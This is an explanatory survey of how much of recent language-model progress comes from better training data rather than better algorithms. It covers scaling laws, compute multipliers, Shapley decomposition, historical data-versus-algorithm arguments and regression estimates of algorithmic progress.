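# How much of recent AI progress comes from better training data

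## What it means to credit progress to data

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by processing an enormous amount of it. Every year, developers need less computation to bring such a model to a given level of ability. *AI software progress*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that these savings are often called "algorithmic progress", although they come from better data as well as better algorithms. Researchers have not settled how much each contributes. The answer matters for forecasts, because good text and good ideas could run out at different times, and for laws that single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The answer also depends on what counts as a gain from data, which can reasonably be defined in several ways.

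The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a model in stages. They first collect raw material, much of it from the internet, and clean it. This work, called curation, consists of extracting, deduplicating, filtering, mixing and sometimes rewriting text. In pretraining, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by training it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning).

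Researchers judge a trained model by its loss or its benchmark scores. Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as MMLU, which has exam-like questions in 57 subjects. Loss changes smoothly, so it is well suited to formulas, but benchmark scores are closer to what people want from a model.

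Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters (its adjustable numbers) on every token, training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### A formula that only counts tokens

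Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. They fitted this scaling law to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a limited number of training tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For the model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356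 = 2.530. These constants are uncertain, but good enough to show how the terms change. The standard error on B alone is about 1,300, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts worse the further one extrapolates it to larger runs.

The formula uses only the number of tokens, D. A billion tokens of textbook text count the same as a billion tokens of spam, so any effect of data quality has to appear as a correction to D or a change in one of the constants.

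The simplest correction multiplies D by a quality factor. If filtering makes each token as useful as two old ones, 20 billion tokens have the same effect as 40 billion did before. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, formalise this by writing the data term as B/(D^β Q^γ), where Q is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the simplest version, Q is the share of tokens that are uncorrupted. They deliberately corrupted training text at seven levels, in datasets of three sizes, and found that loss changed predictably with Q. Better data could equally be represented by a smaller B. With β at 0.366, halving B has the same effect as multiplying the number of tokens by about 6.7.

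Randomly corrupting data is a convenient but not very accurate way to simulate bad data, because data quality only has meaning relative to a chosen measure of performance. A page of celebrity gossip, for example, may contain no errors, but it does little to improve a model's score on a chemistry exam. It might help a fair amount if the model is judged on its ability to chat.

A change in β would matter more, because with a higher β the advantage of better data widens as the dataset grows. The evidence on whether data quality changes β is mixed. Subramanyam and colleagues cite machine translation work in which moderate noise mostly shifted the curve and left its exponent unchanged. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a general belief that datasets help determine the exponents, and cites a finding that the right pruning rule can make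 loss fall exponentially, faster than any power law.

E is harder to interpret than the other constants because it depends on the text used to measure the loss. A model trained and tested on tax forms will have a low loss because forms are repetitive, but it may still be poor at everything else. Researchers therefore can't tell which dataset is better by testing each model on text from its own dataset, and need a common test text or a benchmark. If new data gave a lower E on a common test text, that would mean the old data lacked something that more of it could not supply.

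### The compute multiplier

Researchers express improvements of all kinds in a common unit, the compute multiplier (also called compute-equivalent gain), which is how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one. If an old method reaches 60% on a benchmark with 10²⁴ FLOP and a new one reaches 60% with 2 × 10²³, the multiplier is 5. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI defines effective compute as actual training compute times this gain. A developer who uses the full 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and can expect the score that the old method would have reached with that much actual compute. Epoch AI calls the whole gain software progress, whatever its source. Algorithmic progress in the narrow sense is the part that comes from architecture, optimiser and training method.

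The multiplier is usually inferred. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the standard estimate as the growth in capability that growth in compute does not explain, and compares it to the way economists measure productivity. Such an estimate combines the effects of data and algorithms. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) combines them explicitly, with a single coefficient for "algorithmic and data progress".

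If a quality factor on D makes each new token worth two old ones, a developer with the old data needs twice as many tokens, and so twice the compute, to get the same result. This multiplier of 2 holds for training runs of any size, provided the developer chooses the best model size each time. On a chart of loss against the logarithm of compute, the better data shifts the curve left by a fixed distance.

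For other changes, the equivalent gain in compute depends on scale. Suppose better data lowers E, the loss floor, by 0.05 and changes nothing else. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, matching the new loss using the old data takes about 1.5 times the compute at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and about 50 times at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beyond roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no amount of compute is enough, because the new loss is below the old floor.

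Changes in the exponents also make the multiplier depend on scale, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute, f(C). They compared the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The transformer's multiplier was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower loss. A single number describes such a gain only if the two curves are parallel. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes they are, because there was not enough data to test it.

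Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers of one modern type. The series seems to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with the LSTM, but it shows no gain when compared with an ordinary transformer, because its advantage stays at a factor of 2.

### More tokens, better tokens and better proportions

Someone who credits an advance to "more or better data" may mean only that the developer used more tokens, which is an increase in scale. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the tokens at a fixed model size doubles the compute, and the gain already counts as a gain from compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that repeated passes over the same text also add to D, with diminishing returns. A gain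 from data quality comes from changing the text while the number of tokens and the number of parameters stay fixed.

The ratio of tokens to parameters is a separate matter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion. Because Chinchilla was smaller, they could train it on four times as many tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Both models drew on the same text collection, and apart from small changes to the mix, the tokeniser and the optimiser, they differed only in how the developers divided the compute between parameters and tokens. Under the corrected constants, the better division was equivalent to roughly doubling the compute. Gundlach and colleagues class it as an algorithmic improvement, which seems right because the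 developers had changed a rule for planning training runs, even though the result was a model trained on far more data.

Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio hardly depends on the compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that it varies as compute to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is close to zero when the two exponents are close to each other. The ratio does depend on data quality. If each new token is worth two old ones, the developer should still use about 20 *effective* tokens per parameter, which is about 10 actual tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an experimental result that the optimal ratio is lower on higher-quality data. A laboratory that improves its text but keeps its old ratio therefore loses a little of the benefit. If it also adjusts the ratio, the change is partly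 in data and partly in algorithm.

### Cases on the border

Programs do most of the curating, so even a simple filter is in some sense an algorithm. One workable convention is to credit a gain to data if it reaches the model through the training material. This works well enough for filters, but less well for material that another model produced.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes or rewrites for use in training. Somebody had to invent the procedure, and running it takes compute that the 6ND estimate of training compute leaves out. Generating a token takes about 2 operations for each parameter of the model that writes it. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP to write a trillion tokens, while training a model with 1 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × 10²¹. In this example, an estimate that counts only the training leaves out about 70% of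 the total compute.

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if only the student's compute is counted, but no gain if the teacher's is included. Which figure is right depends on the developer's situation. A company that already owns the teacher and will train fifty students from it does save compute. Even then, Epoch AI notes, effective compute is a poor measure of distillation, which reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer reach higher ones on its largest budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that compute from distillation and synthetic data may distort its own estimates.

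Authors also disagree about how to classify distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, lists it among data improvements. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) group teacher models with high-quality datasets, fine-tuning strategies and good engineering as things that make some companies more efficient than others. Because this group combines data with other factors, it can't provide a separate figure for data.

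Reinforcement learning depends on both data and algorithms. A collection of mathematics problems with automatically checked answers is of little use without a method that can learn from success and failure, and that method needs problems to learn from. Beren Millidge, in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, grants that algorithmic breakthroughs got reinforcement learning working but also calls it "substantially a data breakthrough", because language models had become good enough to solve some of the tasks unaided and so earn the first rewards to learn from. The forum essay treats reinforcement learning as separate from both data and efficiency, as a change that efficiency figures do not capture.

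### Dividing a joint gain

People who agree on what counts as data still need a rule for dividing the credit. Suppose better data alone gives a multiplier of 10, a better model recipe (architecture, optimiser, hyperparameters and schedule) alone gives 4, and the two together give 40. The data multiplier is 2.5 times the recipe multiplier. But multipliers compound, so adding them is meaningless, and this ratio can't be turned into a 71% share of the credit for data (10 parts in 14).

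Counting the raw increase is no better, because data's share depends on which gain comes first. From 1 to 40 is an increase of 39. If the data comes first, it supplies 9 of that, or 23%; if it comes last, it takes the total from 4 to 40 and supplies 92%. Logarithms remove this problem by turning multiplication into addition, so data's share is log 10 / log 40, or 62%, in either order. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* to count a sevenfold gain from the transformer as about 20% of a 20,000-fold total. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) report multipliers of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models as "3.24x more" from data. If the two gains simply multiply, data's share is about 66%.

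Often they do not. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements that they had first measured one at a time, they got a joint multiplier of 7.9, where the product of the separate ones was 21.7. Let the invented data and recipe gains overlap in the same way, so that together they give 20 and not 40. The order of counting now matters even on a log scale:

| Order of counting | Credit to data | Credit to recipe |
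|---|---|---|
| Data first | ×10 (77%) | ×2 (23%) |
| Recipe first | ×5 (54%) | ×4 (46%) |
| Average of both orders | ×7.1 (65%) | ×2.8 (35%) |

The numbers provide no basis for choosing one order over the other. Economists face the same problem whenever inputs combine non-linearly, as *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains. The usual remedy is a Shapley decomposition, a method from cooperative game theory shown in the last row of the table. It averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of adding the causes (two orders for two causes, six for three), and the shares always add up to the whole. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used it to divide gains in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data.

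Averaging over the possible orders is a convention, and it can give strange results. *Who's responsible?* (2019) applies an extended Shapley value to a learning algorithm and its training data together. In one of its examples, several algorithms perform equally well after 300 training points, but one gets more credit because the Shapley average also counts performance on smaller datasets. In reinforcement learning, if the tasks alone give no gain, the training method alone gives none, and the two together give a tenfold gain, each gets half the credit, no matter how much time or money went into writing the tasks.

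## Earlier claims that data matters more than algorithms

Researchers argued that data matters more than algorithms well before anyone measured the effect of either in compute multipliers. Their arguments mix the claim that more data helps with the claim that better data helps when the amount stays the same. Most of the early evidence supports only the claim that more data helps.

### More data for the same learners

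The best-known early experiment grew out of work on a grammar checker. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) considered improving the learning algorithm or its input features, but first tried giving existing algorithms far more text. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. Earlier papers on the task had trained on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested four simple learners on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in corpus size, and was still rising at a billion words.

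In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill compared five learners and found that their ranking changed as the training data grew. The simplest learner, which only counted the words that had appeared next to each confusable word, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The learner that did worst at a million words improved a great deal with more data. This is an early example of a scale-dependent gain, and a reason not to choose algorithms based on small experiments.

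The worst learner with about 20 million words also beat the best learner with one million. More data made up for a worse algorithm, but the same result means that choosing the best learner over the worst could be worth almost twenty times the data. A modern laboratory would highly value an algorithmic improvement of that size.

More text could not fix every error. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one learner still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% to contexts that were too rare in the training text, which more text might fix. Another 42% came from sentences in which the nearby words, the only evidence the learner used, did not settle the answer, so fixing those errors required a better model.

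In 2009, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, turned observations of this kind into a general principle in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They wrote that, in their experience, "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" trained on less data. They pointed to a trillion-word corpus that Google had released three years earlier as counts of word sequences. Its text came from unfiltered web pages and included their spelling and grammatical errors. The older Brown Corpus was clean and carefully annotated but had only a million words, and they judged that the web corpus's millionfold advantage in size outweighed its errors. They also described an algorithm for filling in the missing part of a picture, which did badly with thousands of photos to draw on and quite well with millions.

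Their principle compares simple models that have a lot of data with elaborate models that have little. It leaves out elaborate models with a lot of data, which fairly describes today's language models. Their preference for unfiltered text is also close to the opposite of what people now mean by data quality. Amatriain (2015), an engineering executive at Quora, objected that more data helps only in some cases, and noted that people had misquoted Norvig as dismissing models altogether.

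Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, ran a much larger test on images. They used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images labelled by an algorithm, with about 20% of the labels wrong. They trained the same 101-layer network, ResNet-101, on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set, then fine-tuned each copy to find and name objects in photographs. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of JFT-300M images used.

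However, each copy was trained for four passes over its images, so the one trained on 300 million used 30 times as much compute as the one trained on 10 million. The curve therefore can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more compute. The gains were also fairly modest. A network trained only on ImageNet, the standard public dataset with about 1.2 million training images, scored 77.5% on ImageNet's test. One trained first on JFT-300M and then on ImageNet scored 79.2%, after about eight times as many training steps. Sun and colleagues suspected that they had understated the benefit because they had borrowed their training settings from work on small datasets.

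### Comparing the ages of datasets and algorithms

In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to compare the importance of data and algorithms directly. For six famous AI successes, he counted how many years earlier the key algorithm and the key dataset had appeared.

| Success | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
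| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's software plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He suggested that a lack of good datasets, rather than of algorithms, had been holding the field back, and that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude. A 2017 slide deck from ImageNet quotes his opening claim.

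The figures do not support much of this, mainly because he dated algorithms and datasets by different rules. He traced algorithms back to an early ancestor, but dated some datasets from their latest version. GoogLeNet's algorithm counts as 25 years old because convolutional networks were that old, although GoogLeNet was a new 22-layer design. Watson's texts count as one year old because they were last updated the year before, although they included books from Project Gutenberg, which began in 1971. By the rule he used for algorithms, Watson's data would be 40 years old, twice the age of its algorithm.

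The choice of cases is also a problem because all six are successes. The list has no datasets that led nowhere and no algorithms that sat unused for lack of computing power. A short lag for datasets is also to be expected by default. If a field replaces its standard dataset every five years, the current one will be two and a half years old on average, whatever is limiting progress. A dataset is also part of how researchers define a problem, as the textbook chapter *Datasets* points out, so nobody could have announced near-human performance on ImageNet before ImageNet existed.

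Both game-playing cases fit the theory badly. Deep Blue used its grandmaster games to help choose opening moves but otherwise relied on special chips that searched enormous numbers of positions. The Atari "dataset" was a collection of games, and DeepMind's software produced its own experience by playing them. A year after the essay, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess within 24 hours, starting from random play and given only the rules. If the games it played against itself count as a dataset, its algorithm produced that dataset.

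### Better data at the same size

Some of the early evidence that data quality matters came from Banko and Brill. They compared two ways of choosing examples for people to label. One chose all the examples at random, and the other chose half at random and half from the cases on which a group of classifiers disagreed most. For the same number of labelled examples, the mixed selection gave higher accuracy.

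Banko and Brill also tried automatic labelling. Classifiers trained on a million correctly labelled words were 96.2% accurate at choosing between "then" and "than". Banko and Brill used these classifiers to label another 500 million words and trained on the result. Accepting every automatic label cut accuracy to 76.0% because too many were wrong. Keeping only the labels on which ten classifiers agreed gave 95.9%, which was still no better than before the new text was added. Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%.

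Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that careful labels can make up for a much smaller dataset. On their object-detection test, a network first trained on 30 million noisily labeled JFT images scored 31.9. One first trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million human-checked images, with roughly a third more training steps, scored 34.5. The comparison is not clean because the training settings differed. A network first trained on all 300 million JFT images, with far more compute, scored 36.8.

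In 2021, Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research lab, began promoting what he called "data-centric AI". Forbes' *Andrew Ng Launches A Campaign For Data-Centric AI* (2021) describes the usual approach as holding the data fixed and improving the model. Ng wanted developers to hold the model fixed and improve the data, above all by making it consistent. In a talk published by Scale AI, he gave the example of a steel plant that needed to inspect metal sheets for 39 types of defect. Its system was 76% accurate, and the target was 90%. Ng later told Fortune (2022) that a few dozen or a few hundred well-prepared examples could be enough for some companies.

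Holding the model fixed is the right way to isolate data quality. But Ng was mostly talking about small industrial datasets, where a handful of inconsistent labels can be a large share of the total. Success there is little evidence of how much filtering trillions of tokens of web text helps. He was also giving advice about what to work on next rather than explaining past progress. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, he argued that it was time to work on data because algorithms had already come so far.

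Developers of large language models seemed to draw a different lesson. In 2022 the pseudonymous commentator roon wrote that researchers had once been obsessed with cleaning their datasets, but now fed their models "barely filtered, mostly unedited scrapes of the internet", because scale mattered more than most other things.

### Do all models converge on their dataset?

James Betker argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". He had spent almost a year at OpenAI training a large number of generative models. Given the same dataset, enough parameters and enough training, he wrote, nearly all of them converge to the same point. He gave the example of large image generators, which produce the same images whether they are built on convolutional networks or transformers.

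Betker's note is short and contains no measurements. Banko and Brill's experiments give it limited support. When one of their learners trained on a million words made a mistake, another got the same case right about 26% of the time. With a billion words, this fell to 16%, so the learners' mistakes had become more alike. But their mistakes still differed, and the simplest learner had fallen behind. Betker could reply that that learner was too simple to count as a model with enough parameters.

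Betker could be completely right even if data does not account for most software progress. His claim is about where training ends up, while a compute multiplier measures how much less compute a model needs to get there. In principle, the dataset could determine the end point entirely while algorithms supplied all of the savings in compute. For example, two architectures could share the same loss floor, E, while one needs ten times the compute to come equally close to it. Betker allows for this, since he describes architecture and optimiser as means of delivering compute efficiently. The distinction matters because real training runs stop well short of the floor. The model with 1 billion parameters in the earlier example finishes about 0.71 above it.

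### The same data with better models

ImageNet is the best counterexample to the idea that data matters more than algorithms. Its creator, Fei-Fei Li, started work on it when, as she later put it, "people did not believe in data". According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, sceptics doubted that the algorithms of the time would benefit from so many images.

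Sceptics of these claims were partly right. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the second-best entry left the right label out of its top five guesses for 26.2% of images. The winner, a convolutional network called AlexNet, did so for 15.3%. AlexNet was trained with some extra images, but a version trained only on the competition's own images still had an error of 16.4%. Five years later, Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-101 from scratch on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and got an error of 6.1% on its validation images. The error had fallen by more than half with almost the same training set. The gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer is a similar case in language.

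Better models also made extra data more useful. Sun and colleagues found that replacing ImageNet with JFT-300M improved object detection by 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and by 3 points for a 152-layer one. An earlier team had trained on 100 million images from Flickr and seen performance level off. Sun and colleagues attributed this mainly to the team's older, smaller networks and partly to noisier, less varied images. Some of the benefit of a large dataset therefore comes from the data and the model together.

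Compute also contributed to the fall in ImageNet error. Researchers had much faster chips in 2017 than in 2012 and used them to train deeper networks, so the improvement cannot all be credited to architecture. To separate the contributions, researchers need data on many models that differ in size, training data and date, which is what studies that decompose progress in computer vision use.

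## Regression estimates from published models

To separate the causes of progress statistically, researchers collect the release dates of many models, their parameter and token counts or training compute, and their performance. They then estimate how much performance improves with compute, and how much it improves over time at the same compute. Hardly any records include a measure of data quality, so its effect is counted in one of the other terms.

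### Image recognition

The earliest of these estimates kept the data fixed, which avoided the problem. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained popular image classifiers on ImageNet and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The compute required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* notes that Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period.

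All of these networks learned from the same images, so better data cannot explain the gain. Hernandez and Brown call part of the gain "data efficiency", by which they mean that newer networks needed fewer passes over ImageNet. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes, the gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold.

The choice of performance target matters more, because the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold between easy and hard targets. Later algorithms look unimportant if early networks could have reached the target with a bit more compute, but they seem to explain all the progress if no affordable amount of compute would have been enough.

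In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula similar to a scaling law to about a hundred published classifiers. They estimated that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho and colleagues report that the study's Shapley decomposition attributes 25–70% of the gains to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data.

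"Data" here means the number of training images. More than half of the classifiers were trained on the same million or so images from ImageNet, so data quality hardly varied and even the effect of quantity is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu also found that most algorithmic advances reduced the need for compute rather than for images. That result may not apply to language models, because their developers kept changing the text they trained on.

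### Effective parameters and effective data

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models from 2012 to 2023. They collected over 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers. For 231 of them, they knew the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the loss on one of three test texts. Two of the texts, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles, and the third is the Penn Treebank, an older collection. To stop a few papers from dominating the result, they kept at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 of the 231.

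Their formula starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but lets each parameter and each token become more useful every year:

N_eff = N × e^(g·t)

D_eff = D × e^(h·t)

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. The formula has no loss floor, E, because there was not enough data to estimate it precisely. Including one did not change the results in practice.

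Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate g + h. In the published model, g is about 0.06 and h is about 0.90, for a total of 0.96. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year and halves about every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tested around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

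Ho and colleagues extrapolate this pace to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold in that time, so on a log scale it accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute. The 22,000-fold estimate is fragile. A halving every 8.4 months compounds to a gain of about 7,400-fold over nine years and 20,000-fold over ten, and no comparison in the dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also warn that the extrapolation ignores how gains depend on scale, since some old techniques stop helping in large models and some new ones would do little for small models.

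Almost all of the estimated gain is in h, the growth of effective data. This is weak evidence that data drives progress, because the yearly trends behind g and h are not statistically significant on their own. A higher estimate of one also comes with a lower estimate of the other, so only their sum is reasonably stable. Anson Ho, joint first author of the study, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

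Even a precise estimate of h would not show how much of the gain comes from better data. Suppose one laboratory filters its text so that each token is worth two old ones, while another improves its optimiser so that a model learns twice as much from each token. Both have doubled D_eff, so the formula cannot separate the two causes. Ho and colleagues write that whether the gain comes from better data or from better use of data "is not a question that our model equips us to answer."

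Later readers have sometimes overlooked that estimates of algorithmic progress can include gains from better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists algorithms and data, including data quality, as separate drivers of progress, then cites a 2024 study for a gain in algorithmic efficiency of 2 to 6 times a year. That matches the range that Ho and colleagues found, which includes any gain from better data.

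Ho and colleagues also used a Shapley decomposition to divide the improvement between pairs of models among four causes. From a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, they attribute:

- 48.6% to more parameters
- 32.4% to more training tokens
- 2.1% to more effective use of each parameter
- 16.8% to more effective data per token

In this formula, better data can only appear in the 16.8% attributed to effective data, so it explains at most a modest part of the total improvement, most of which came from scale. Efficiency gains account for the 18.9 percentage points that did not come from scale. Effective data makes up 89% of those points, so data quality could account for anywhere from none to 89% of the efficiency gain. If the comparison starts from a 2018 transformer, the share of effective data in the total improvement drops to 6.4%.

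Loss on the test texts probably reflects only part of the improvement from better data. Adding mathematics problems and computer code to the training mix may make a model much better at those tasks but no better at predicting Wikipedia articles, and perhaps slightly worse if the new material displaces encyclopaedic text. Adding more Wikipedia would lower the loss without making the model much better at anything else. WikiText and the Penn Treebank also come with training text that resembles the test text more closely than a web scrape does, so switching from that training text to the open web counts as a move to worse data by this measure.

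### Selection bias

The formula assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, drops this assumption by adding a term ε for how far a laboratory is ahead of or behind the average for its year. For simplicity, he considers only the data part of the formula. With s for β × h, taking logarithms gives:

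ln L = ln B − β ln D − s·t − β·ε

The rate of progress is s/β. Researchers can observe the loss, the number of tokens and the date, but not ε. If laboratories with larger datasets also tend to have better software, a regression attributes part of the software's effect to the number of tokens. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress too low. If laboratories with better software use smaller datasets, perhaps because they can lead without scaling up as much, both errors are reversed.

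Whitfill derives the size of the error in a large sample:

error in h = −(h + d) × c/(v + c)

Here d is the yearly growth rate of dataset size, c is the covariance between ln D and ε, and v is the variance in ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. The error is largest when laboratories in the same year all use datasets of about the same size, because ln D then varies little apart from its trend.

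Whitfill writes about algorithms, but ε can also include data quality. A company with a strong data team may have both more and cleaner text, so some of the benefit of clean text may look like a benefit of scale. Filtering has the opposite effect, because it raises quality by removing tokens. It is hard to say which effect is stronger across the 231 models.

Whitfill tested how large the error could be by simulating losses for the study's actual dataset sizes and dates, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between ln D and ε was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

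Experiments that keep the software fixed and vary the number of tokens also give some evidence of the actual error. They put β at about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. If Ho and colleagues' s is right and β should be 0.37, their estimate of h, the growth rate of effective data, is about nine times too high. Correcting it would lower h from 0.90 to about 0.10, so effective data would grow 1.1-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold and take about seven years to double.

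Whitfill acknowledges that this argument is rough. Ho and colleagues suggest that their exponent may be low because of the range of models they had, since about 80% of those with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. If whatever lowered β also lowered s in proportion, the ratio would still be right. Still, Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his essay for Epoch AI.

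### Estimates from benchmarks

For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho worked with four new co-authors to replace loss on old texts with benchmark scores. Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the team first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Then they fitted this line, where C is capability and F is training compute:

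C = k ln F + b

They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes. They treated the models in a family as sharing the same algorithms and data, so that differences in capability within a family reflect compute. This partly answers Whitfill's objection. Everything else, including data quality, goes into b. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute requirement falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

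Twelve models are not many for estimating k. The LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families give yearly gains of 5 and 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the team could not explain the difference. They also tried several other methods:

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the LLaMA families, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| The same, but for the models with the highest b at each date | 9 | 3–40 |
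| k from the LLaMA families and Qwen 2.5, with distilled models included | 5 | not given |
| k from all models, ignoring dates | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20 | 7–40 |
| Comparing models of similar capability | 10 | 2–400 |

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software. If researchers estimate k without accounting for the date, they attribute some of the effect of better software to compute, which explains the low figure of 2.7. Including the date avoids this, but then the regression has to separate the effects of two things that rose together.

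Comparing models of similar capability is the most direct method, but unusual pairs can badly distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction repeated every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, prefers this method because it is simple and can use more models. The essay covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several thresholds on the index, Scher selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The median estimate across thresholds is a gain of 16× per year. An average weighted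 by Scher's judgement gives 57×, rounded up to 60× in the title. Neither summary is very reliable, because the estimates for individual thresholds range from about 2× to 30,000× per year. Scher's overall estimate is 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

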